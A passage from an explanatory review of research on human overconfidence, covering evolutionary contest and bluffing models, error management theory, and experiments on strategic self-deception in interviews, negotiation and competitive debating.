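- **The useful bias can go either way.** The theorem shows that some bias survives, but depending on the game it may be underconfidence.
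- **Others must respond to the bias.** The main proof assumes that players see each other's preferences perfectly, though repeated play could sometimes teach them how to respond. In one example, bias also survives when players see each other's preferences with some error.

Less bias survives when others can see it less often. If the producers know each other's biases in half their encounters, the stable bias falls from 0.53 to 0.26. If they know in one encounter in ten, it is 0.05, and if they never know, it is zero.

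Being surer of winning can also make people try less hard. *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) finds that a player with intermediate confidence works harder than her rival, but one with low or high confidence works less hard. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), by the same authors, studies contests in which players overestimate how much their effort affects the result. More overconfidence raises effort when overconfidence is low relative to the number of players, and lowers effort when overconfidence is high.

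Suppose four people compete with equal effort, and each one's chance of winning is her share of the total effort, or 25%. If one of them thinks her effort counts three times as much as other people's, she puts her chance at 50%, and extra work looks more worthwhile to her than it is. If she thinks it counts twenty times as much, she puts her chance at 87% and sees little point in doing more, so rivals who know this have less reason to be intimidated.

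### Bluffing

A rival can't observe private confidence directly. If people could display confidence without penalty, accurate players would display it too, and Heifetz and colleagues argue that everyone would then ignore it. They suggest that people nevertheless reveal something through body language and past behaviour, and that faking may carry a penalty. When they add such a penalty to their example, some bias survives, but people display more of it than they have. If the penalty is the square of the gap between the displayed and the real bias, the producers' real bias is 0.42 and their displayed bias is 0.53. *Self-confidence and strategic behavior* (2018) also reports experimental evidence that people take their rivals into account when they state their confidence.

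Li and colleagues let overconfidence and bluffing evolve as separate traits, so contestants can copy one from a successful neighbour without copying the other. Each contestant has a fixed real strength between 0 and 1. Overconfidence adds to the strength she thinks she has, and bluffing adds to the strength she shows. In the basic case, she claims the prize if the strength she thinks she has exceeds the strength her rival shows. Rivals can see her bluffing but not her overconfidence, so her overconfidence can't scare them off.

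When nobody punished bluffers, contestants who bluffed little died out first, followed by those with little overconfidence, which left a population with high levels of both. Overconfidence is useful because it offsets other people's bluffs. For example, suppose a contestant with a strength of 0.6 meets one with a strength of 0.5 who bluffs by 0.4 and so appears to have 0.9. The stronger contestant gives up a prize she would have won if she judges her own strength accurately, but claims it if she overrates herself by 0.4 and thinks she has 1.0. When everyone bluffs by 0.4 and overrates themselves by 0.4, the stronger side claims and the weaker side backs down, just as if they were all honest and accurate.

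With punishment, the loser of a fight could have both traits reset to the lowest levels in the population. No single type took over any more. Contestants with little of either trait lived alongside others who were moderately overconfident and bluffed heavily. Li and colleagues report these further results:

- Bluffing always settled at a higher level than overconfidence. They attribute this to bluffing having an immediate benefit.
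- Making everyone readier to fight reduced both traits substantially, because fights reveal real strength. Making punishment more likely reduced them only slightly.
- Under the harshest conditions, overconfidence almost died out. Bluffing held up better when contestants had 8 or 16 neighbours instead of 4.
- Stronger contestants kept higher levels of both traits, because they rarely lost fights.

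The fall in overconfidence is partly built into the model. Punishment directly resets a loser's overconfidence, instead of taking away some of her winnings and letting selection reduce overconfidence. It can also apply to any loser, including one who never bluffed. The simulations are therefore better evidence that bluffing can encourage overconfidence than that real punishment would reduce it.

### Evidence from negotiation

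The bargaining experiment by Soldà and colleagues offers a partial test of this question. A coloured ball made some participants more confident than others, and this confidence reduced the total in some pairs but not in others.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Share of the original prize kept by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both confident | 23 | 54% |
| One confident | 102 | 80% |
| Neither confident | 24 | 78% |

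In pairs with one confident partner, confidence raised that partner's share without lowering the total. The joint loss appeared only when both partners were confident, and there were just 23 such pairs. Soldà and colleagues conclude more broadly that confident negotiators gain over their partners but cause joint losses. They estimate that a rise of 10 percentage points in a pair's combined confidence cost the pair about 4% of the prize, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 8%. But they assumed that the total falls steadily as confidence rises, and the average total was no lower in pairs with one confident partner than in pairs with none.

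In many of the negotiations, each partner held out for the other to give in. Only 6% of pairs agreed at once, while 33% agreed just as the prize began to shrink. In pairs with one confident partner, that partner averaged 55% of what remained, which implies getting the larger share about two thirds of the time. In Gannon and Zhang's model, a visibly committed player would get the larger share every time.

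It is unclear how much of this advantage came from partners noticing the confidence. The rules barred participants from revealing the colour of their ball, but more confident participants were more likely to write that they deserved the larger share or would not back down, and outside raters judged such messages more confident. But confidence had much the same effect on the results after the researchers controlled for these claims. Confident people may have done better just because they held out longer. The experiment did not test this directly by showing some participants their partner's ball and hiding it from others.

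## Does selection favour false beliefs, or only bold behaviour?

The contest models show that boldness can be an advantage, but they don't show that it has to come from a false belief. A contestant who overrates herself can claim the same prizes and lose the same fights as one who judges herself accurately but accepts more risk. Selection by payoff depends only on those results, so it can't favour one over the other.

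### The same acts from different beliefs

Subtracting a contestant's own strength from both sides of Johnson and Fowler's claiming rule gives an equivalent rule:

own strength + k > rival's apparent strength ⟺ rival's apparent strength − own strength < k

Under the rule on the left, she overrates her strength by k and claims when she thinks she is stronger. Under the rule on the right, she judges her strength correctly and claims whenever her rival looks less than k stronger. If k is 0.5, she claims under both rules against a rival who looks 0.3 stronger, but not against one who looks 0.6 stronger.

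Van Veelen and Nowak describe two ways in which a brain could produce the winning strategy when fights do little harm. It could overestimate its own strength and follow a simple rule of fighting only when it thinks it is stronger. Or it could judge its own strength accurately and work out that some rivals are worth fighting even if they seem slightly stronger. Van Veelen and Nowak leave the question of which describes humans better to future research.

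A contestant with accurate beliefs can calculate that the bold threshold is best. Take the earlier population in which V = 2, c = 1, errors are plus or minus 0.5 and everyone is overconfident with k = 0.5. If a rival looks 0.3 stronger than she is, he is either 0.2 weaker or 0.8 stronger. Small gaps in strength are more common than large ones, so there is a 57% chance that he is weaker. In that case she gets the prize but has to fight for it half the time, which is worth 1.5 on average. If he is stronger, she loses a fight, which is worth −1. Claiming is therefore worth about 0.4 on average. Claiming against rivals who look more than 0.5 stronger would bring only defeats, as before, so her best threshold is exactly 0.5.

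In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) argue that cognitive biases can be optimal, whereas outcome biases are suboptimal. In the population above, an overconfident contestant has a cognitive bias because she is wrong about her strength, but she behaves optimally. A contestant with accurate beliefs who claims only when she looks stronger has an outcome bias because she earns less than she could. Marshall and colleagues consider explanations of overconfidence based on contests or self-deception incomplete. They suggest that theorists may also need to study how the mechanisms behind behaviour evolve and what limits these mechanisms impose.

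The objection also applies when rivals can see each other's confidence. In the earlier commitment example, with V = 3 and c = 2, Ana's rival backed down because Ana wrongly expected to gain 0.4 from a fight. If Ana knew that her chance of winning was 50% but enjoyed fighting enough to value it at 0.9, she would still expect to gain 1.5 − 2 + 0.9 = 0.4. A rival who could see this would also back down.

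The equivalence fails if the belief itself changes the result. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) cites a model by Compte and Postlewaite in which biased beliefs about the chances of success improve performance. For example, a tennis player who is sure of her serve may serve better, but a willingness to take risks would not have this effect. A false belief might also help someone persuade others. Neither effect exists in Johnson and Fowler's contest, where strength is fixed and beliefs are hidden.

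### Error management theory

Psychologists have had much the same dispute over error management theory, which Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000. According to the theory, if one kind of mistake has repeatedly done more harm than another, selection favours a bias towards the less harmful one.

In *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), Haselton and Nettle give the example of an animal that must decide whether a long thin object is a snake or a stick, in a place with nine sticks for every snake. Suppose the animal loses 1 point by moving away from a stick and 10 by staying near a snake. If it can't tell them apart at all, it loses 90 points by moving away from 100 such objects and 100 points by ignoring them. It therefore does better to move away every time, even though this is a mistake in 90% of cases. They apply similar reasoning to optimism, arguing that when failure does little harm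 and success is valuable, people do better to overrate their chances than to judge them accurately.

But the animal doesn't have to mistake sticks for snakes. If it knows that the chance of a snake is 10%, it should still move away, because moving away is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

McKay and Efferson (2010) make this objection in *The Subtleties of Error Management* with an imaginary George Clooney, who approaches any woman he thinks has at least a 1% chance of being interested. If 2% of women are interested and he knows this, he will approach every woman he meets, and 98% will reject him. A threshold of 1% implies that a missed opportunity is 99 times as bad for him as a rejection. If each rejection counts as one unit of harm, approaching 100 women brings him 98 units and spares him 198. He looks wildly overconfident even though his private confidence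 is accurate.

McKay and Efferson trace the confusion partly to Haselton and Nettle's definition of adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, anyone who steps around a stick in case it is a snake believes that it is one. The theory then adds little to standard decision theory, in which people weigh each possible mistake by how much harm it would do.

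A stronger version of the theory would be that selection favours false beliefs themselves. McKay and Efferson think this is possible, but only if something prevents people from forming accurate ones. For example, people tend to judge that an approaching sound will arrive sooner than it does, which is safer than getting ready late. But it would be better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and get ready early anyway. False beliefs can also lead to other losses, since a man who thinks every woman is interested in him will waste a lot of time, even though he will miss no opportunities.

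Jefferson (2017), in *Born to be Biased*, raises a similar problem for optimism. Suppose someone thinks she has a 40% chance of success when it is really 20%. If trying is worthwhile at 20%, an accurate estimate would also have justified it. Let failure cost 1. If success brings 9, trying is worthwhile at any chance above 10%, so both estimates lead her to try. If success brings 2, she needs a chance above 33%, so only the false estimate leads her to try, and she loses 0.4 on average. So if someone weighs costs and benefits correctly, overrating her chances changes her decision only when it makes her take a bad bet.

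Overestimating the odds could help someone who is too cautious. If she refuses anything with less than a one-in-three chance of success, however large the prize, an accurate estimate of 20% would make her turn down the chance to win 9. A false estimate of 40% gets her to try, and she gains 1 on average. Jefferson suggests that optimism may work somewhat like this, by making calculated risks feel less risky.

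Jefferson also doubts that the evidence on optimism fits error management theory:

- **Most studies record expectations, not actions.** Someone who thinks she is unlikely to be mugged may be taking precautions, or may see no need for them.
- **Optimism can make people complacent.** During a flu outbreak at a college, unrealistically optimistic students were less inclined to take precautions such as washing their hands. However, a study of HIV-positive men linked optimism to healthier behaviour.
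- **Optimism can raise the cost of failure.** People who overrate their chances in business may put more time and money into a venture that fails.
- **Optimism depends on things unrelated to costs and benefits.** People are less optimistic when they expect to have to justify their predictions, and more optimistic when they can picture a typical victim who is unlike them.

Jefferson accepts that a useful bias can sometimes do harm. But the theory requires people to be optimistic mainly where failure has minor consequences and success is valuable, and she finds no compelling evidence that they are. The theory's defenders could reply that the bias suited the conditions in which humans evolved. That claim would be narrower than Haselton and Nettle's, which also covers modern goals such as success in college.

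### Why a false belief might evolve anyway

In *The evolution of error* (2013), Johnson, Blumstein, Fowler and Haselton defend error management theory. They acknowledge that individuals in Johnson and Fowler's model behave just like a fully informed rational actor who adds a "risk premium" to every decision. But they argue that real brains have limited information and that evolution produces imperfect designs. A false belief might have evolved because it took fewer resources to produce, allowed faster responses or used existing mental machinery. It might also have been the best available improvement, if selection could reach a better design only through worse ones.

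An overconfident contestant does need less information. She only has to compare two strengths, whereas the accurate contestant who calculated her threshold had to know the value of the prize, the harm from a fight, the size of her errors and how rivals behave. But a contestant with accurate beliefs could also follow a simple rule, such as "claim unless the rival looks more than 0.5 stronger", and selection could adjust the number in that rule as easily as it could adjust k. Simplicity therefore explains why evolution might produce rules of thumb instead of full calculation, but not why those rules should include a false belief.

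Selection works on existing machinery and is limited to the improvements it can reach, so it could have favoured a false belief if, for example, our ancestors' sense of their own strength was easier to alter than their willingness to fight. Johnson and colleagues offer no direct evidence that this happened with overconfidence. They cite neuroscience research to support the view that biases often affect beliefs and not just behaviour, but that research doesn't explain why the biases evolved.

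McKay and Efferson also argue that it is less clear what would prevent accurate beliefs if the mind consists of specialised modules, as many evolutionary psychologists think. If these modules work independently, selection could improve one without harming the others. One possible obstacle is the resources that the necessary brain circuitry would require.

Fox (2024) revises the theory by proposing that people inherit an ability to learn, from experience and from others, which mistakes are harmful, instead of inheriting fixed biases. If so, people's biases should change as they learn about new harms.

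### How to tell them apart

Researchers can't separate the two explanations by watching people compete, because both predict the same behaviour. McKay and Efferson say an experiment has to create a situation where biased and accurate beliefs lead to different choices.

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tried to separate the effects of costs from those of beliefs. In Zurich, 670 people guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. They knew red had a one-in-three chance, and each received a private signal that was right 60% of the time. Either mistake cost 6 francs in some sessions, while wrongly guessing blue cost 12 in others.

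After a red signal, the chance of red is 43% in both versions. Someone with accurate beliefs and no other information should guess blue if both mistakes cost the same. If wrongly guessing blue costs twice as much as wrongly guessing red, she should guess red, because red is then the better guess whenever its chance is above 33%. People did guess red much more often when the costs were unequal.

The researchers also tried to trigger a false belief by telling some participants that the experimenters would "reward" or "punish" them if the state was red. This wording was meant to activate a supposed human tendency to see hidden agents behind events, but it had no detectable effect. The experiment is good evidence that costs alone can change people's choices. It is weaker evidence against evolved false beliefs, because a small change in wording may not be enough to trigger one, and the experiment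 didn't involve beliefs about one's own ability.

Bets on one's own performance are a more direct test of private confidence. An experimenter can let someone choose whether to try for a prize by beating a random opponent in a quiz or by entering a lottery with a 60% chance of winning. However boldly she behaves in a fight, she should choose the quiz only if she believes her chance of winning it is above 60%.

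Researchers could also check whether the bias affects unrelated decisions. If someone is bold because she overrates her strength, she should also misjudge how much she can lift. If she judges her strength accurately but is more willing to fight, she should estimate correctly how much she can lift. A general taste for risk would show up in games of pure chance, where strength is irrelevant. Johnson and colleagues note that biases can carry over from one area of life to another, citing group loyalties that evolved in small societies and now undermine cooperation in large ones.

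Other biases may keep a false belief from showing in behaviour. *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* (2026) argues that overconfidence evolved together with loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, and that loss aversion partly offsets the harm overconfidence does to decisions. For example, someone might think she has a 60% chance of winning a bet when the true chance is 50%, but give losses one and a half times the weight of gains. She would value a bet to win or lose 1 at 0.6 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0, the same value that an accurate person without loss aversion would give it. Her bets would look unbiased even though her private confidence was too high.

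### How common is true overconfidence?

The contest models concern overplacement, but people don't consistently rank themselves too high. Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 ten-question quizzes and paid them for scoring well and for predicting scores accurately.

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 |

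In Moore and Healy's study, the students tended to rank themselves too high on easy quizzes and too low on hard ones, with no systematic overplacement. A fixed positive bias k can't explain this reversal, because it would make people rank themselves too high on both. Johnson and Fowler's model allows for underconfidence when the stakes are low relative to the cost of fighting, but not because a task is difficult. Moore and Healy's explanation, that people know less about others than about themselves, fits the pattern better.

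Grieco and Hogarth tested that explanation in four experiments. It predicted how people estimated their own performance. When people compared themselves with others, they were not overconfident, and they were extremely underconfident when they chose between several alternatives.

Rational people can also appear overconfident. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra proved that a population with no bias can produce many of the usual survey results, as Protte (2025) discusses in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*.

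Suppose 50 of 100 drivers are good and never have accidents. The other 50 are bad, and each has a 40% chance of an accident in their first year. After a year, 20 drivers have had an accident and know they are bad. The other 80 consist of 50 good drivers and 30 bad ones, so each should put the chance of being good at 50/80, or 62.5%. If a survey asks all 100 drivers whether they are probably in the better half, 80 will say yes, and all 80 will have reasoned correctly.

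Accurate beliefs limit how sure people can be. Averaged over everyone, the chance of being in the top half has to be 50%. If 94% of professors say they are probably better teachers than the median, they can all be rational only if their average confidence is at most 0.5/0.94, or about 53%. A survey can't show whether people exceed this limit unless it asks how sure they are.

In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) designed tests that account for this problem. They still found overplacement in two experiments, but both used easy quizzes, where Moore and Healy's explanation also predicts overplacement.

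Betting experiments have produced conflicting results. In 2005, Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini had people vote on whether to award a bonus to the top half of the group on a knowledge test or let each person roll a die for a 50% chance of winning it. When the test was hard and the money was real, only 39% voted for the test, which suggested underplacement, the tendency to rank oneself too low relative to others.

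Protte repeated this version online with verbal analogy questions, and the result reversed. The test won 74.4% of the vote against a lottery like the original one, and 71.7% against a lottery in which exactly half the participants would win. By Benoît and Dubra's reasoning, even these majorities could be rational, because a voter had reason to choose the test if she thought her chance of finishing in the top half was just slightly above 50%.

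The new test was also easier. Participants got 12.8 of 20 questions right on average, compared with about 7 in the original. Three sample questions may also have encouraged them too much, because the samples were untimed and the real questions had a 30-second limit. Of those who got all three samples right, 83% voted for the test, compared with 10% of those who got none right.

The votes didn't always reflect what people believed about their own ability. Protte also analysed a larger group of 272 participants. Of the 98 who expected to do no better than average, about 41% still voted for the test. Some people who chose the test said they wanted control over the result, which would lead them to bet on themselves without being overconfident.

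The participants' predictions, which don't depend on this preference, did show some overplacement. Before the test, participants expected to score about one point above the group average. After seeing their own scores, they estimated that they had beaten it by only about 0.3 points.

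## Does believing your own exaggeration make you more persuasive?

Believing your own exaggeration probably makes you more persuasive, although the effect looks modest and the evidence comes from few experiments. People who expect to gain by persuading others become privately more confident, and in one experiment, randomly raising people's private confidence made them more convincing. A false belief can therefore persuade in a way that bold behaviour alone cannot, as long as listeners respond to what a speaker really thinks. It is less clear whether this advantage outweighs the mistakes that false beliefs cause.

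### Trivers's theory

The biologist Robert Trivers sketched the idea in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals deceive one another, selection should favour those that can spot deception. It should then also favour some self-deception, because a deceiver that doesn't know the truth can't give it away.

A salesman who privately gives a machine a 60% chance of lasting five years but tells customers 95% has to keep both numbers in mind, and his face or voice may betray the lower one. If he convinces himself of the 95%, he no longer has a lower number to hide. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add that believing the claim spares him the mental effort of lying and may soften the punishment if customers find out that he was wrong. They argue that people also use self-deception to display more confidence than they should,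 which brings social advantages. Forming a falsely high private belief because it helps to persuade others is called strategic self-deception.

Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, objects to most claims about useful illusions because selection could have produced bold behaviour without false beliefs. He makes an exception for Trivers's theory because it involves an audience trying to detect deception.

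Pinker also argues that an inflated belief counts as self-deception only if the mind holds an accurate version as well and keeps it from the part that deals with other people. Experiments on the theory record only one private estimate at a time, so they can show that beliefs become inflated, but not that an accurate version remains.

Trivers's theory depends on four claims:

- People who lie about their confidence give off cues.
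- Listeners pick up on these cues.
- People's private confidence rises when they stand to gain by persuading someone.
- The gain in persuasiveness is worth more than the mistakes the false belief causes.

### Can listeners tell?

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) report in *Deception and Self-Deception* that people without professional training are generally not very good at detecting lies, although research they cite identifies dilated pupils and fake smiles as reliable signs of lying. In a study they cite by Belot and van de Ven, buyers who interviewed sellers face to face detected fraudulent sellers only somewhat more often than they would have by guessing.

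Believing your own exaggeration might make you more persuasive even if listeners are only slightly able to detect lies. Suppose a listener disbelieves 55% of bluffs and 45% of sincere claims. A speaker who comes to believe his own exaggeration is then believed 55% of the time instead of 45%. If being believed is worth €15, he gains an average of €1.50 per claim.

### Confidence before an interview

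Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether people become more confident when they expect to persuade someone. At a laboratory in Munich, 288 people worked on 15 visual puzzles from an intelligence test, in anonymous groups of four. The experimenters then told half of them, the contestants, that they could earn €15 by convincing an interviewer that they had scored among the top two in their group. The other half did not yet know about the interviews.

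Everyone then estimated their chance of being in the top two. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters had them choose between betting on their own result and entering lotteries with known odds, with a prize of €3 either way. They also stressed that no other participant would see the estimates.

Contestants' estimates averaged 62.0%, compared with 57.8% in the uninformed group. Accurate estimates would average 50%, so both groups were overconfident. The prospect of an interview accounts for about a third of the contestants' overconfidence.

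This comparison is fragile. If the interviews made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up 4.9% of the time, just under the usual limit of 5%. One person in the uninformed group had estimated only a 5% chance of being in the top two. Without that person, the gap falls from 4.2 to about 3.8 points and is no longer statistically significant. Schwardmann and van der Weele reply that this person was in fact outside the top two, and that Trivers's theory predicts more such realism among people who have nobody to persuade.

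Their follow-up experiment with 400 people is stronger evidence. Contestants averaged 60.8%, compared with 54.4% for the uninformed group. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. With both experiments combined, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 3 to 9 points. However, the same researchers recruited both samples from the same laboratory's pool of volunteers, so the follow-up was not an independent replication.

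In the follow-up, the effect was stronger among people who thought that confidence helps in such interviews, which suggests that they raised their estimates to persuade. The researchers found no evidence that people did so to feel less guilty about lying, to enjoy the thought of winning or to appear consistent to the experimenter.

### Luck and persuasion

Confident people may be more persuasive because they are also better looking or more outgoing, so comparing confident contestants with unconfident ones would not show the effect of confidence itself. To isolate that effect, Schwardmann and van der Weele changed contestants' confidence partly at random.

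Before the interviews, each contestant saw a coloured ball that indicated her result with 75% accuracy, like the one in the bargaining experiment. A black ball meant that she was in the top two, and a red ball meant that she was not.

Suppose two contestants both finished outside the top two, and both put their chances of a top-two finish at 50%. One then sees a red ball, which should lower her estimate to 25%, while the other sees a black ball, which should raise his to 75%. They differ only in which ball they happened to see, so if interviewers consistently rate people like him higher than people like her, the ball must be the cause.

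The uninformed half of the participants then served as interviewers. Each contestant met four of them and spoke only one sentence, giving their percentage chance of being in the top two, so that contestants couldn't mention the ball. The interviewers had a few seconds to study each contestant's face and body language and could win money by rating contestants accurately.

Among contestants with the same actual result, a black ball raised interviewers' ratings by 5.7 points on a 100-point scale. These figures imply that the ball had raised private confidence by about 18 points, so each extra point of confidence added about 0.32 points to the rating. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.07 to 0.57, because the estimate comes from only 96 contestants. The estimate also assumes that the ball affected ratings only through confidence. If the good news of a black ball also put contestants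 in a better mood, and interviewers rated cheerful people higher, some of the effect would come from mood instead.

Trivers's theory requires private confidence to matter even when two people say the same thing. When the researchers controlled for the percentage each contestant stated, each extra point of private confidence still added 0.29 points to the contestant's rating. If two contestants both said "80%", but one believed it and the other privately thought 60%, the believer would get a rating about 6 points higher. This result is less secure than the main one because contestants chose what to say instead of being randomly assigned a percentage to state.

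Stating a higher number also helped, by about 0.28 points for each point stated. Contestants could therefore gain by bluffing, as advisers sometimes do when they overstate their certainty, but sincerity gave them an additional advantage. If everyone deceived themselves, listeners might stop trusting sincere claims, depending on how much overconfidence harms the speaker.

In another third of the sessions, interviewers first took a three-minute tutorial on spotting lies, which told them to look for fidgeting, face-touching, fast breathing and facial expressions that did not match the person's words. The researchers expected private confidence to matter more to these interviewers, because they would be better at catching bluffs. Taken at face value, the results suggest the opposite. Trained interviewers did not respond to confidence, but they rated contestants who really were in the top two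 about 14 points higher.

But the random feedback failed in these sessions because very few contestants saw a ball that contradicted their actual result. Confidence and performance nearly always went together, so the researchers could not separate their effects. The experiment leaves open whether self-deception becomes more useful when listeners are better at detecting lies.

### Choosing which answers to check

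People might become more confident by looking for good news. *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 600 people online and 100 students in a laboratory. Participants took a 30-question general knowledge test. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own score. The other half estimated their score first and then wrote the essay. The researchers paid participants for both persuasive essays and accurate estimates.

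Online, people who wrote the essay first thought they had got 23.2 answers right, compared with 22.5 in the other group. Both groups averaged nearly 24, so writing it first made people less underconfident about their scores. But both groups overrated their rank. Those who wrote first thought they had beaten 73% of participants, and the others thought 70%. In the laboratory, people who wrote first overestimated their scores by 1.3 answers on average, while the others underestimated theirs by 1.6.

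Some participants could choose ten questions and see whether they had answered them correctly before starting their first task.

| Setting and first task | Correct answers among the ten they checked | Compared with their whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Online, essay | 80% | About the same |
| Online, accurate estimate | 67% | 12 points lower |
| Laboratory, essay | 75% | 12 points higher |
| Laboratory, accurate estimate | 62% | 5 points lower |

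Both online and in the laboratory, people about to write an essay saw better results than people about to make an estimate. In the laboratory, the essay writers picked a flattering sample of their answers. Online, they saw a fair sample, and the gap arose because the people making estimates concentrated on questions they had got wrong. The researchers also expected the essay to inflate confidence more when people could choose their own feedback, but they found no clear evidence of this.

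One weakness is that some participants estimated their scores after writing the essay, so arguing for themselves may have changed their minds, whether or not they needed to believe their case to write well. Schwardmann and van der Weele avoided this by asking for estimates before the interviews, though some contestants may already have been rehearsing.

Reviewers also gave higher score estimates to people who wrote first, at 22.4 answers against 21.8. To attribute this to confidence, the researchers had to assume that the order of the tasks affected the essays only by changing how confident the writers were. They call this assumption restrictive, because writing first could have changed the essays in other ways, for example if the test was fresher in the writer's memory. In the abstract of the published version, Soldà and colleagues describe the evidence on persuasiveness as only suggestive.

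### Debaters and their assigned side

Experienced persuaders also come to believe their own case. For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers randomly assigned each team to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement, and gave the teams 15 minutes to prepare.

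Just before each debate, the debaters estimated the probability that factual statements were true. Those arguing for the motion rated statements that helped their side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win most of the other debates on the same motion. Because this question excluded the debater's own debate, it measured confidence in the assigned position, not in the debater's ability. The experiment therefore supports Trivers's broader idea about persuasion, but not the specific claim that people overrate themselves.

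Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not clearly narrow these gaps. More experienced debaters were about half as biased on the factual statements, but no less biased about their side's chances of winning.

Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the same data and confirmed the main results. When they controlled for debaters' beliefs at the start of the competition, the gap in factual beliefs fell only from 7.2 to 6.2 points. They also found that people arguing for a motion moved about 9 points towards it, while those arguing against it did not move away and may even have moved 1 or 2 points towards it.

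Both sides may have persuaded themselves, although the figures look as if only one did. The same figures would arise if hearing the motion moved everyone about 5 points towards it, and preparing a side then moved each group about 4 points in its own direction. In support of this explanation, Schwardmann and colleagues found that the beliefs of the judges, who had no side to argue, fell between those of the two groups.

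The debaters may not have needed a false belief to persuade. On average, they thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. Self-persuasion could therefore be a by-product of preparing a case, and might occur even if it didn't help the speaker.

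Random assignment also allowed a test of whether believing a position helps debaters persuade. Judges gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose assigned side matched what they already thought. But the relationship did not meet the usual standard of statistical significance, and Schwardmann and colleagues say it needs confirmation. Brunetti and colleagues could not rerun this analysis because the original team had withheld the individual scores to protect the debaters' identities.

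### Flattery from someone with a motive

Burro and Castagnetti (2024), in *The ego is no fool*, found no sign that people believe flattering messages when someone else profits from their belief. The 317 receivers, recruited in Peru, each took an intelligence test and then got a message about their rank, from 1 (the best) to 10. The sender knew the true rank but could lie. In one version, the sender earned more if the receiver guessed a high rank, while the receiver earned more for guessing correctly. For comparison, other receivers guessed a rank that the computer had drawn at random, unrelated to their intelligence.

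Good news about their intelligence influenced receivers no more than good news about a random number, though it should have if vanity made people gullible. When senders gained from flattery, receivers guessed an average rank of 4.6 for their intelligence and 4.3 for the random number (lower is better), so flattery about intelligence worked slightly less well. A message that was better than receivers expected improved their guess by more than two ranks, about equally in both cases.

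In another version, senders earned more if receivers guessed a low rank. Receivers did not resist bad news about their intelligence any more than bad news about a random number. Burro and Castagnetti calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.71 ranks, so they could have missed a smaller one.

These results seem to conflict with the interview experiment, but the two designs differ in ways that matter for Trivers's theory.

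| | Schwardmann and van der Weele | Burro and Castagnetti |
|---|---|---|
| Who tries to persuade | The person whose ability is in question | Someone else |
| What an inflated belief could bring that person | A better chance of €15 | Only lower pay for a wrong guess |
| Source of the good news | Her own impression of the test | A stranger who may be lying for money |

The receivers had nobody to persuade, so they had nothing to gain strategically from deceiving themselves, and Trivers's theory does not predict that they would. If people inflated their beliefs mainly because it felt good, the flattery should have worked. The null result therefore counts more against that explanation than against Trivers's. It is not decisive, because the receivers may have wanted to believe the flattery but found the sender's motive too obvious to ignore.

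The form of the message may matter too. Burro and Castagnetti compare their results with those from a similar game by Hagenbach and Saucet, in which senders could name several ranks but had to include the true one. Receivers in that game also resisted flattery. But when senders gained from a low guess, receivers were less sceptical of messages about their own intelligence than of messages about something neutral. Hagenbach and Saucet's participants also played repeatedly, while Burro and Castagnetti's played once, so it is unclear which difference explains the results.

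### What the false belief costs

False beliefs cost people almost nothing in the laboratory experiments. Suppose a contestant in the interview experiment has an accurate estimate of 50% but inflates it by 4.2 points. She makes a worse choice only if the lottery's odds fall between 50% and 54.2%. If all odds are equally likely, this happens 4.2% of the time, and when it does, her chance of winning the €3 prize falls by 2.1 points on average. Her expected loss is about a quarter of a cent, while even a 1-point better chance of earning €15 in the interview would be worth 15 cents. The experiment therefore shows that people inflate their beliefs when mistakes cost almost nothing, which is much easier to explain than inflating them when mistakes are expensive.

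In their online debating competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues scored debaters' estimates with a rule based on the Brier score and varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50. The larger prize made no clear difference to the gap in factual beliefs. It appeared to reduce the gap in confidence from about 9 points to 5, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the possibility that it had no effect.

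They estimate that self-persuasion cost debaters about 19 cents per question with the small prize and €2 with the large one, because debaters were about 4 percentage points less likely to win than judges who answered the same questions. These estimates are probably too high. Under their scoring rule, moving an accurate estimate by 4 percentage points lowers the chance of winning by only 0.04², or 0.16 percentage points, which is an expected loss of 8 cents with the large prize. Unless a few debaters had very large biases, most of the gap must have come from something other than self-persuasion, such as the judges knowing more.

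Outside experiments, the losses can be much larger. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research showing that financial advisers put their own money into the underperforming funds they earn commission for selling, and that mortgage sales staff did worse than other people on their own property investments around the financial crisis of 2007–8. We would expect both patterns if salespeople came to believe their own pitch, but the advisers may have chosen to sell those funds because they already believed in them. Neither finding shows whether sincerity brought in enough extra sales to cover the losses.

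## Why would anyone believe a confidence report that costs nothing to give?

A free confidence report is believable when the speaker would lose by misleading the listener. Partners who want the same result can therefore use each other's reports to decide whose judgement to follow. If a speaker wants to seem somewhat surer than she is, listeners can't trust exact numbers, but they can still learn something from vaguer words. They learn nothing if she wants to seem much surer.

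### Partners with the same goal

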